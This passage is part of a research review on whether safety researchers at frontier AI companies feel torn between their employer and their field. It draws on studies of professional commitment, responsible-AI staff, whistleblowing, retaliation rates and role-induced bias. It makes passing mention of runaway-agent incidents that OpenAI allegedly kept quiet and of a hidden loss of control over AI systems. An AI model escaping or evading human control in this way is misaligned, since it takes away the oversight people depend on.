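The Michigan researchers had expected people who deal with outsiders to suffer more than most. Keller and Holland (1975) tested this in *Boundary-Spanning Roles in a Research and Development Organization*. Professional staff who did more boundary-spanning work did not report more conflict or ambiguity, and they tended to be more satisfied with their jobs. This was a small study of one organisation, but it suggests that dealing with outsiders need not make technical staff unhappy. The purpose of the contact probably matters. An engineer who asks a university about a new material learns something useful to the employer without harming anyone. Giving an investigator evidence against one's own employer is a different sort of contact, and we can infer little about it from Keller and Holland's result.

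### Commitment to the company and to the profession

QIC-WD's *Occupational Commitment* gives typical questionnaire statements about commitment to a profession: that the person is proud to belong to it, that changing to another would be too difficult, and that they stay out of loyalty. These reasons for staying differ, and someone who feels trapped in a profession may have no particular wish to defend its standards. Parallel questionnaires about employers make the same distinctions.

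People who are more committed to their profession tend to be more committed to their employer too, which would not be expected if loyalty were a fixed amount divided between the two. *The Dynamic Relation Between Organizational and Professional Commitment* (Chang and Choi, 2007) reports two estimates of the correlation, .43 from Wallace (1993), who pooled 11 studies, and .42 from Mathieu and Zajac (1990). On the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 64 of every 100 people with above-average commitment to their profession would also be above average in commitment to their employer. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Occupational Commitment* (Lee, Carswell and Allen, 2000) drew on 76 samples and also found a positive relationship.

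This correlation is easy to explain. A company that gives a scientist good problems, competent colleagues and decent equipment helps her be a good scientist, so she is likely to be grateful to the company and glad of her career. Part of the correlation may come from the questionnaires themselves. The same person fills in both in one sitting, and the statements are often nearly identical except that "company" becomes "profession", so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both.

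Chang and Choi's own study is the closest in this literature to the staff of a frontier AI company. They surveyed 204 people with doctorates, mostly in engineering, at the research centres of two large Korean electronics firms. The correlation between the two commitments was only .17. Imprecise measurement explains some of the difference from Wallace's figure. The reliability of the two scales was .88 and .69, where 1 would mean no random error, and the standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of their product:

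.17 ÷ √(.88 × .69) ≈ .22

That is still about half of Wallace's estimate. The two loyalties may therefore be closer to independent than mutually supporting among highly trained industrial researchers, though there is no sign of a trade-off between them.

Average commitment to the company and to the profession varied with time in the job. People who had been there for three to six months scored 5.39 out of 7 for commitment to the company and 4.83 for commitment to the profession. Among those who had been there for seven to twelve months, the scores were 4.56 and 5.38. Chang and Choi suggest that new recruits arrive with high hopes, become disappointed, and turn back to their profession to justify their choice of career. Commitment to the company was again higher, at 5.25, among people with more than three years' service.

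Chang and Choi compared different people at different stages and did not follow anyone over time, so their evidence for this account is limited. Some of the disappointed employees may have left, which would raise the average among those who stayed, and the group with seven to twelve months' service had only 27 people. The account could still fit a safety researcher who joins for the mission and learns in her first year how launches really work.

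### When the two commitments clash

Lee and colleagues found that the strength of the relationship between commitment to the profession and commitment to the employer depended on how compatible the two were. Thornton had similarly found that junior college teachers' commitments to their college and profession were more likely to be compatible where the college judged and supervised them as professionals. These findings support Glaser's view of scientists over Gouldner's original division into cosmopolitans and locals.

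Commitment to an employer and commitment to a profession also seem to have different sources. Kwon and Banks (2004) studied internal auditors, who check a company's accounts and controls while on its payroll, a position similar to that of a safety researcher. As Chang and Choi describe the results, auditors' commitment to their organisation was associated with its sales and the type of organisation it was. Their commitment to the profession was associated with support for the profession and with features of the work itself, such as whether they could see a task through from start to finish. Auditors could therefore lose their loyalty to a company without becoming less committed to auditing, and safety researchers could presumably lose faith in their executives while still believing in their work.

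These correlations can't rule out a severe conflict in one person, because they compare people with each other. The researcher with the log may love her company and her field, and if she filled in the questionnaires on Monday, she would count as evidence that the two loyalties go together. By Friday she has to act against one of them, yet she would probably still give much the same answers. A colleague who cared little about either would find the choice easier. Commitment to both may be common and pleasant most of the time, but the same attachment may make a conflict painful when it comes.

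The surveys also leave out people who found the conflict of loyalties unbearable and changed jobs, so the results make companies look more harmonious than they have been.

### The price of freedom to publish

The pay people will give up for professional freedom is better evidence than their agreement with a statement about pride. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral work and had several job offers each. Stern compared the offers made to the same person, because the best scientists can get both high pay and freedom to publish, which makes a plain comparison of salaries misleading. Jobs that gave more freedom to do science paid less. An earlier version of the paper put the average discount at firms that allowed publication at 25%. The pattern disappeared when Stern ignored which offers had gone to whom.

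Not everyone values this freedom. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about trade-offs between pay and publishing. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money. But among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would do so without extra pay. People who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society required more pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money required less. Respondents stated these preferences without having to act on them, whereas Stern's biologists had real job offers.

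Together, the two studies suggest that companies sort their staff before any conflict arises. A firm that restricts publication will tend to attract people who don't mind, so a later survey of its staff would find little tension over secrecy. A larger salary may do little to reconcile a safety researcher to secrecy if she wants to publish a test because rival companies could use it to catch a dangerous model. But she may accept the secrecy because she thinks she can do the most good by working on the company's unreleased models.

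### Ethics and responsible-AI staff

Before researchers took much interest in safety staff at frontier companies, they interviewed people whose job was to make technology companies' products fairer, more transparent or less intrusive. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd called such employees "ethics owners". These employees had to answer outside criticism while working among colleagues who trusted in merit, markets and technical fixes. They got things done most easily when they could turn a moral objection into a product requirement, which was harder when the objection was to the product as a whole.

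Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Much of the responsible AI work the practitioners described was a reaction to bad publicity or other outside pressure, and it often brought them little reward. Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 practitioners for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns, the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in the companies' metrics, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that practitioners relied on. Practitioners who continued despite these obstacles took on personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised groups.

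Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, looked beyond specialists. They surveyed 115 software engineers and other technical workers and interviewed 21, across several countries and many kinds of organisation. Participants' concerns ranged from ordinary bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many knew what troubled them but lacked the power or financial security to act. This is a fairly clear case of person-role conflict, and training them to recognise ethical problems would not have helped.

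*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025 and finds real improvement. In the earliest studies, a developer might discover a bias by chance and raise it over coffee, and at least one company told staff to respond to public calamities, or ideally avoid them, rather than look for harmful bias. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests, internal audits and oversight boards. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which is rare in this literature, and they thought AI ethics was taken more seriously by the second interview.

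Despite this, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in studies from 2019 through the most recent ones. Formal job titles and processes evidently don't settle which work takes priority. Deng and colleagues also report that when companies brought clinicians and ethicists into healthcare projects, these outside experts worried that the push to reach the market quickly conflicted with medical ethics and standards of care. The employee who invited them must then take their objections to people who are trying to ship a product, much as the safety researcher takes the investigator's request to her manager.

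The review counts a study among the 120 if the problem comes up in it, so the count does not mean that three quarters of practitioners feel neglected. Researchers who ask people about difficulties in their work will hear about them. The 106 interview studies had 27 participants on average. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though the review doesn't seem to flatter the industry.

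These findings may apply only partly to safety researchers at frontier companies. The organisational problems look similar, and OpenAI's disbanding of its short-lived safety teams resembles the reorganisations that Ali and colleagues heard about. But the reviewed studies most often covered fairness testing, explaining a model's outputs and keeping records, and presumably few of the practitioners thought that their employer might cause human extinction. Safety researchers often have more technical prestige, and at some companies their work is part of the founding mission, so they may have more influence than an ethics specialist did in 2019. They may also find it harder to accept losing an argument as part of the job.

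### Researchers at frontier AI companies

The most relevant recent interviews appear in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at a frontier AI company, four had done so before, and the others came from universities, nonprofits and the rest of the industry. The interviewers asked whether AI systems would come to do AI research themselves, what might go wrong, and how companies and governments should respond.

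Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The people at frontier companies took the prospect of explosive progress more seriously than the academics did. This suggests that employees do not simply keep their peace of mind by playing down the danger. At least some researchers help to build systems at companies whose central research programme they regard as a grave risk, or could see their colleagues doing so. Benton's description of terrified colleagues at Anthropic is less unusual than it might seem.

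Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to keep their most capable coding and research models increasingly to themselves. They worried mainly that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up in secret. If they are right, fewer outsiders will be able to see the most capable models, and employees will know more that the safety community would like to know. Employees' duties of discretion and candour, which seldom conflicted when companies released their best models, would then conflict more often.

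Almost all participants favoured measures to increase transparency, but they were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI system crossed them. Support for transparency does not necessarily mean that company staff resent their employers' secrecy. A researcher can want a law that makes every company disclose its results and still think it wrong, or foolish, to disclose her own company's results before that law exists. She might also want the law because it would relieve her of the choice.

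One participant, who had founded a startup, thought that superintelligence is the main concern for many researchers, while the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". This comes close to describing two parties with different goals, but it is an outsider's remark. Field and colleagues asked about risk, deployment and governance, and did not measure commitment to employer or field. They also recruited research scientists in general, so their results do not show how safety researchers feel. Neither they nor Deng and colleagues, in their review, directly asked safety researchers at frontier companies whether they feel torn between employer and community.

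*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) interviewed experts in AI safety and ethics, several of whom doubted the rigour or neutrality of industry research. One objected that people trust companies for employing the best scientists, even though the companies have a commercial reason to make their models seem robust. Others pointed to industry's advantages, including data on how people actually use AI systems. One participant thought the AI safety community was probably prejudiced against traditional academia.

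For a safety researcher at a company, this adds a difficulty that the commitment questionnaires don't measure. She may do careful work, get permission to publish it, and still find that colleagues elsewhere discount it because of who pays her. Their suspicion is reasonable as a general policy, since readers cannot see what the company held back, but it is hard on the individual. If she cares about her standing in the field, she might press her employer to release more data. She might also decide that outsiders will never be satisfied and stop trying.

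### What employees will tell an interviewer

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Ten of them came through personal networks, including those of an AI safety training programme. Nobody knows how the other 157 would have answered. Those most worried about secrecy might have been keen to talk, or they might have thought it unsafe. These biases push in opposite directions, so guessing cannot correct for them.

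Participants were anonymous, could skip questions and could check their quotations before publication. Even with these sensible protections, an employee who faces a real conflict between employer and field has more reason than most to keep quiet about it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses the same problem for outside reviewers who ask staff whether a company follows its own safety rules. Employees may censor themselves because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement, because their answers could have legal consequences, or because everyone at the company gains when a model is released or the company's value rises. All of these could also affect an academic interview. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI staff could no longer tell what they may say to outsiders, and staff in that position would be taking a risk by answering at all.

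An employer can survey its own staff and get far more replies, as Boeing did with its certification engineers, but employees must trust that their managers will not work out who wrote what. The 2025 paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements do and do not cover. However, anonymity is difficult to promise to a small safety team, because the details that make an answer useful, such as which test went wrong and who overruled whom, may identify the respondent.

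## Studies of whistleblowers

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Most employees who report wrongdoing at work tell a manager, and in large surveys most describe no punishment. But in studies of whistleblowers who became publicly known or phoned a support line, most lost their jobs. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers found their subjects.

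### The decision to report

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) divides whistleblowing into four decisions, two by the person who sees possible wrongdoing and two by the organisation. The observer first decides whether the activity is illegal, immoral or illegitimate. She is more likely to decide that it is if the evidence is clear, or if the activity conflicts with her own values or the organisation's stated ones. She then decides whether to report it. She is more likely to do so if the harm is serious, if she knows where to complain and expects it to work, if she sees no other way to stop the activity, and if she could find another job. The organisation then decides whether to stop the activity, and finally whether to punish her. The sequence can repeat if her complaint fails inside the organisation and she takes it outside.

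Suppose the manager of the researcher with the redacted log finally says no, and the evaluator publishes a report with the wrong conclusion. She knows the report is wrong, but she does not know whether anyone at her company acted wrongly, because protecting an unannounced model is a legitimate reason to redact. If she decides that misleading the evaluator was still wrong, she must judge whether it is serious enough to raise with someone above her manager and whether anyone there would correct it. The company decides separately whether to correct the error and how to treat her, so it could send the evaluator a correction and still move her off the project.

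Near and Miceli's account has no separate step in which the observer asks whether acting is her responsibility, a question that psychologists who study bystanders in emergencies treat as crucial. On a team of ten safety researchers, each may assume that another has already spoken up, even though finding dangers is every member's job. An official duty to report also doesn't remove the pressure to keep quiet. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department auditor who said he was moved against his will after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts.

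Near and Miceli expected hope of success to matter more than fear. They reasoned that if a complaint is not going to work, the observer has no need to think about the punishment. In a survey of federal employees, about 80% chose effectiveness as one of the two things that would most encourage them to report, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Those who had seen apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it when the wrongdoing was serious and they had convincing evidence.

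The theory explains the organisation's response mostly in terms of power. An employer is less free to punish someone it cannot easily replace, and has more reason to punish her when it has no alternative to the activity she objects to. Both conditions may apply to a safety researcher at a frontier AI company. Her skills are scarce, but if she objects to releasing the company's main product, the company may feel it has nothing else to sell.

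### Saying and doing

Researchers often study whistleblowing by describing an invented case and asking people what they would do, because real whistleblowers are hard to find. Oelrich (2021) reports in *Intention without action?* that one team needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them.

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had done so. Studies of intentions may therefore make whistleblowers look more predictable than they are. These correlations do not show what share of people who say they would report then stay silent. Near and Miceli have separately argued that people state the intention far more often than they act on it.

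Oelrich compared hypothetical and real decisions in a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. The same factors mattered in both, but employees underestimated two of them when the case was hypothetical: retaliation, and the company's compliance measures, such as training, a code of conduct and a designated compliance officer. For these two factors, the result seems to conflict with Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's 2005 finding. Oelrich's survey is better suited to the comparison because it used a single design, while Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had to combine studies with different methods and lacked data on several variables. However, employees described their real decisions afterward, and someone who stayed silent may remember the danger as greater than it seemed at the time.

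If Oelrich is right, a safety researcher who says she would speak up may mean it but misjudge how much the risk to her job will affect her decision. A company's reporting channel may also help more than its staff expect. Oelrich found no evidence that rank or status made people more likely to report, contrary to what Near and Miceli had proposed.

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares surveys of 13,432 federal employees in 1992 and about 42,000 in 2010. In 2010, 97% said that danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report something, while only 16% said this of a cash award. About 11% had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and about 35% of those had not reported it. This failure to report is compatible with the 97% figure because few of the real cases involved danger. Of those who had seen such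 activity, 39% said the most serious case was waste from a badly managed programme, and only about 5% said it was a danger to public health or safety.

### Are whistleblowers disloyal?

Near and Miceli drew on case studies by Alan Westin, in which the great majority of corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal. They had first told management about practices that could get the firm into trouble, and went outside the firm only after they were rejected and punished. Near and Miceli expected loyalty to fall during this process, so measuring it after the dispute would understate how loyal whistleblowers were when they first complained. But Westin's whistleblowers were describing their own motives, and few people would call themselves disloyal.

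Employers may see a complaint differently depending on where it goes. Odri et al. (2025) note that theorists class internal reporting as a way of helping the organisation, while external reporting may look like a threat. Experiments that set fairness against loyalty can test this conflict more directly than case studies.

The best evidence of mixed motives comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It used about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed it. Employees or outsiders, rather than management or the board, exposed 152 of the cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator.

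One of these employees was Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy. He tried to profit by betting against its shares, but stopped when he realised he was breaking insider-trading rules. He then gave information to an investor who was betting against the company, but got nothing in return. He also gave it to lawyers, who gave him a small consulting contract, and offered it to a newspaper, which would not pay. He was hardly a loyal employee, but he suffered for what he did, as he could not find another job and had to leave his home town. Of the employees whose names became known, 35% may have wanted to avoid legal liability of their own.

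Evidence that a whistleblower had a grudge or hoped for a reward does not show that the accusation is false. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30% of the money it recovers, and healthcare companies do much of their business with the government. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and only 14% in other industries. Weak lawsuits were, if anything, rarer in healthcare, so the prospect of a reward does not seem to have produced many bad accusations.

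### Do they go outside first?

Of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing in 2010, 33% told their immediate supervisor, 20% a higher supervisor and 9% a senior agency official. About 5% went to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. Another 1.8% told Congress, 0.6% an advocacy group outside the government and 0.6% the news media. Respondents could choose several answers, and the survey did not record the order of their reports, but so few contacted the news media that going to the media first must have been rare.

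Outsiders get a different impression because they seldom hear about complaints that managers quietly dealt with. Even famous cases can mislead them. Sherron Watkins became known as the Enron whistleblower, but she took her concerns to the company's chairman, and Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with first exposing the fraud.

Frontier AI companies invite outside evaluators to examine their systems, which blurs the line between reporting a concern inside the company and reporting it outside. A researcher who tells the evaluator METR about a failed test may be doing her job, sharing more than she is allowed to, or blowing the whistle, depending on what the evaluation agreement covers and what she thinks the company has done. Surveys that ask whether someone told "management" or "the media" have no category for telling an evaluator.

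### How often employers retaliate

Estimates of retaliation vary widely. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes a survey, co-written by Miceli, in which about 8% of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey of American workers, 22% of those who reported wrongdoing said the same, according to CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012). Among federal employees whom others had identified as the source of a report, the Merit Systems Protection Board found that 37% in 1992 and 36% in 2010 described reprisals or threats of them.

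Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have lost the job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. A study published in 1999 by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe is the usual source for the belief that retaliation is almost certain. Rothschild described it to Joshi (2005) in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*. The study covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing but kept silent. Among whistleblowers who reported only internally, 69% lost their jobs or had to resign or retire, compared with about 84% of those who reported outside their organization. Of all the whistleblowers, 84% described severe depression or anxiety, and 66% a severe financial decline.

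| Source | People studied | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* | Internal auditors who reported misconduct | Any retaliation they described | About 8% |
| CFA Institute | US workers who reported wrongdoing | Any retaliation they described | 22% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Federal employees identified as the source, 2010 | Reprisal or threat of reprisal | 36% |
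| Dyck and colleagues | About 17 named employees in large fraud cases | Job loss, forced resignation or changed duties | 82% |
| Rothschild and Miethe | Whistleblowers found through a support line | Job loss, forced resignation or retirement | 69% internal, 84% external |

The two highest figures are based on the narrowest definitions, which makes the contrast stranger. One would expect fewer people to lose their jobs than to suffer any kind of retaliation.

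The samples probably explain this. Rothschild found her whistleblowers through a man who ran a support service. Nearly 1,000 people had called his toll-free number after *Parade* magazine printed it, and he shared their phone numbers with her. An employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem had little reason to call. Similarly, Dyck and colleagues could trace only people whose names appeared in press coverage of a major fraud.

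An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Imagine 1,000 employees who report wrongdoing, of whom 200 suffer retaliation, a true rate of 20%. Those 200 are more likely to sue, call a helpline or talk to a journalist. Suppose 15% of them become publicly known, which makes 30 people, compared with 1% of the other 800, which makes 8. A researcher who studies the 38 known cases will find a retaliation rate of

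30 ÷ (30 + 8) ≈ 79%,

about four times the true rate. More generally, if the true rate is *r* and retaliation makes a person *k* times as likely to become known, the rate among known cases is *kr* ÷ (*kr* + 1 − *r*). Here *k* is 15. If it were only 5, the researcher would still find 56%.

Staff surveys, by contrast, understate the rate of reprisal because they miss people who have lost their jobs. If 50 of the 200 lost their jobs, a survey of current staff could reach only the other 150, among 950 remaining reporters, and would put the rate at about 16%. In the Board's 2010 results, 9% of those who described reprisals or threats said that their agency had fired them. The Board called this odd, because people who had lost their jobs should not have been in the sample unless they had returned to government work.

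Sampling could therefore account for most of the spread, though this doesn't prove that it does. Employees who exposed huge frauds threatened the careers of everyone at the top, and probably did face harsher treatment than someone who reported a wasteful contract. Dyck and colleagues also point out that people who expected the worst would have kept quiet, so the consequences they observed may be milder than those an average employee would face. But their 82% is based on very few people, some of them unusual. One was a vice president of HealthSouth who received a 27-month sentence. Another was the newly appointed chief executive of the telecoms firm ICG, who forced it to reveal its misconduct, left soon afterwards and was running another company within a year.

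Many people who report ordinary wrongdoing inside an organisation therefore suffer no retaliation, but the risk is still considerable. In 2010, 43% of federal employees who made a report said that others had identified them as its source, and 36% of those identified faced reprisals or threats. If the rest faced none, about 15% of all those who reported did (.43 × .36 ≈ .15). Rewards were rarer. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1984) reports that 11% of identified employees in the Board's 1980 survey said management had given them credit. In 2010, only 7% said so.

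Formal punishment was also less common than social punishment. Of the roughly 400 people who described reprisals or threats in 2010, 64% said that coworkers or managers had shunned them, 54% described verbal harassment or intimidation, and 39% had lost a promotion. The Board asked inspectors general what they would tell someone they cared about who was considering a disclosure to an inspector general's office. Many would encourage it, but most added a warning about the possible consequences.

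Conditions may have worsened since then. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* says that perceptions of reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. These figures seem to include people who saw reprisal happen to someone else, so they are not comparable with the 36%.

### Reporting a crime and warning of a risk

Nearly all these studies concern past conduct that was illegal or at least broke the organisation's rules. Safety researchers at AI companies often object to something lawful that has not yet done harm. Near and Miceli's definition excludes attempts to change things an organisation has a legitimate right to do. They add that legitimacy depends on who is judging. A researcher who thinks a release is immoral could therefore still count as a whistleblower, though her manager could reasonably see the same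 complaint as a disagreement about strategy.

Some AI disclosures do fit the older pattern. If an employee revealed one of the runaway-agent incidents that OpenAI allegedly kept quiet about, others could check the account against the logs. Benton's warning about a hidden loss of control doesn't rest on a single event that others could check, and people who accept all his facts may still disagree about the danger.

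This matters for the first two decisions in the model. Miceli and Near found that serious harm and convincing evidence both encourage reporting. An accountant who discovers a fraud may have both, because she can point to a false entry and estimate the loss. A researcher who fears a catastrophe is worried about far more serious harm, but her evidence may be an ambiguous test result that her colleagues read differently. The surveys give little idea whether the seriousness of the harm or the weakness of the evidence would affect her decision more.

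Safe releases settle a dispute about risk only slowly. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that a release causes a serious accident at 10%, her company puts it at 1%, and nothing goes wrong. She gave a safe outcome a 90% chance and the company gave it 99%, so someone who found both equally credible beforehand should now favour the company by 99 to 90, or about 52% to 48%. The company would be wrong to cite this first safe release as proof that she was alarmist. It would take about 23 similar and independent releases, all safe, for the odds to reach nine to one.

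Studies of fraud rely on outcomes to separate serious accusations from frivolous ones. Dyck and colleagues left out lawsuits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Warnings about AI have no comparable filter, which also makes retaliation harder to identify. A manager who removes a researcher for exaggerating a risk may be punishing an honest warning, or may sincerely think the researcher has poor judgement. Near and Miceli allow that an organisation may act legitimately against someone whose charge it believes is frivolous.

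The low rate among internal auditors may not apply to safety researchers, although both have the job of finding problems. Most of the auditors' cases involved waste, embezzlement or bribes taken by employees, and a company usually wants to know who is stealing from it. A safety researcher who finds that the next model is too dangerous to release is criticising something her employer wants to do. An auditor who reports that the chief executive has falsified the accounts is a better comparison, but the survey probably included few such cases.

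Safety researchers may be better protected than the employees in these studies because the safety community gives them somewhere else to work and people who may admire them for speaking out. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed problems at Xerox, said that Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again", whereas Benton could announce a move to METR. Near and Miceli would expect employees with such alternatives to report more readily, because they depend less on their employer. Safety researchers stand to lose access to the company's models and influence over its decisions instead, and none of the surveys measured those losses.

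A warning sign can also go unheeded without any retaliation, as the agents' message board did at OpenAI. The four-decision model assumes that an organisation understands what its employees report.

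## Experiments on loyalty and biased judgement

Surveys of whistleblowers cannot show that loyalty keeps people quiet, because loyal employees may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who thinks about loyalty, or who takes which side in a dispute. People who have just written in praise of fairness are somewhat more willing to report wrongdoing than people who have just written in praise of loyalty. People assigned to represent one side of a dispute tend to believe that the evidence favours it, sometimes within an hour. This second effect may matter more for AI safety, because a researcher won't report a danger if she has convinced herself that it doesn't exist.

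### Fairness against loyalty

For *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays small sums for small tasks. In one experiment, participants wrote three short essays on why being just matters more than being loyal, or the reverse. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the culprit were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a close relative. The researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, telling them that the essays and the ratings belonged to separate studies so that fewer would guess the purpose.

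In another experiment, participants wrote about fairness or loyalty among the site's workers, did a short typing task, and saw careless work that they believed was the previous participant's. They could then report that person by rating whether the researchers should block him from future studies and whether he had broken the site's rules.

| Participants | What they rated | Average after writing on fairness | Average after writing on loyalty | *d* |
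|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | Reporting imagined offences | 4.98 | 4.47 | .47 |
| 151 | The same, presented as a separate study | 4.67 | 4.30 | .36 |
| 157 | Reporting a careless worker | 4.36 | 3.72 | .37 |

The last column is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the ratings follow bell curves, a *d* of .37 means that a randomly chosen person from the fairness group would give a higher rating than one from the loyalty group about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

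The essays made the most difference when the culprit was close to the participant. In the first experiment, the averages for reporting a relative were 4.44 and 3.56, but for a stranger they were 5.48 and 5.37, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Loyalty might therefore restrain a safety researcher more when her report would hurt a teammate than when it would hurt an executive she has never met.

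None of the experiments had a group that wrote about neither value, so they can't show whether writing about fairness encouraged reporting or writing about loyalty discouraged it. Participants also lost nothing by reporting the careless worker. Waytz and colleagues warned in *The New York Times* that a five-minute writing task would not turn government contractors into leakers.

Loyalty can also encourage people to speak up. In an experiment by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman, people prompted to think about loyalty to their group became more willing to report unethical behaviour. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, mention this result but find the opposite pattern among American federal employees. They used the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey to compare 1,764 people who had reported wrongdoing with 1,312 who had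 seen it and kept quiet. Their analysis took account of 14 factors at once, including job satisfaction and fear of reprisal.

Each extra point on a five-point scale of concern for others multiplied the odds of having reported by 1.32. Each extra point on a four-point scale of concern about loyalty multiplied them by 0.88. About 57% of these employees had reported. From that baseline, an extra point of concern for others would raise the chance of reporting to about 64%, and an extra point of concern about loyalty would lower it to about 54%. The loyalty result became borderline when the team also accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

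As in Oelrich's survey, hindsight may bias the answers, because people who stayed silent may stress loyalty afterwards to justify their silence. The loyalty scale also included worries about damaging relations with coworkers, which could simply be fear of being disliked. To address the hindsight problem, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 employed people about their values before revealing that the study concerned whistleblowing. The same two values predicted willingness to report, and none of the other 12 factors did. But participants were again responding to an imagined case.

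Neither value predicted whether federal employees reported inside or outside their agencies. Employees who thought their organisation was fair, or who had received more instruction in how to report wrongdoing, were more likely to report internally. A frontier AI company that worries about leaks therefore has a practical reason to teach its staff how to report wrongdoing.

The conflict between fairness and loyalty only roughly describes a safety researcher's position. If she tells an outside evaluator about a failed test, her employer may call her disloyal, but she may be acting out of loyalty to her field or to the company's founding mission. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers also choose between narrower and wider loyalties, and that reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to may make them less reluctant to report.

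### Judgement that follows the side

All this assumes that the researcher already thinks something is wrong. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues studied the earlier stage, when people are still reading the evidence, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Some learned which side they were on before reading, and others only after they had read everything and guessed what a real judge had awarded.

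According to Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, participants earned a dollar for guessing within $5,000 of the judge's award, and every $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth another dollar. Each pair then had half an hour to settle, paying mock legal fees for delay. If they didn't settle, they had to accept the judge's figure of $30,560.

Of the pairs who knew their sides before reading the testimony, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their sides afterwards. Everyone knew their side by the time they bargained, so greed and bluffing cannot easily explain the difference. People seem to have read the same testimony differently depending on what they wanted it to show. Autor suggests that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later.

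The true effect is probably smaller than the original experiment suggested. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found that knowing one's role early again reduced settlements, but by much less. A statistical comparison of the old and new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless called the replication a success, partly because participants who gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side accounted for the drop in settlements. The replication is therefore better evidence for the proposed explanation than for the size of the original effect.

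Stronger evidence comes from *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020). Over six semesters, 391 law students held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case, in randomly assigned roles as lawyers for the government, lawyers for the defendant or judges. Most had half an hour or less to read and ten minutes to argue. Afterwards they anonymously predicted who would win. Half of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. The 30-percentage-point gap between the two groups of lawyers had a margin of error of 11 points and went in the same direction every semester.

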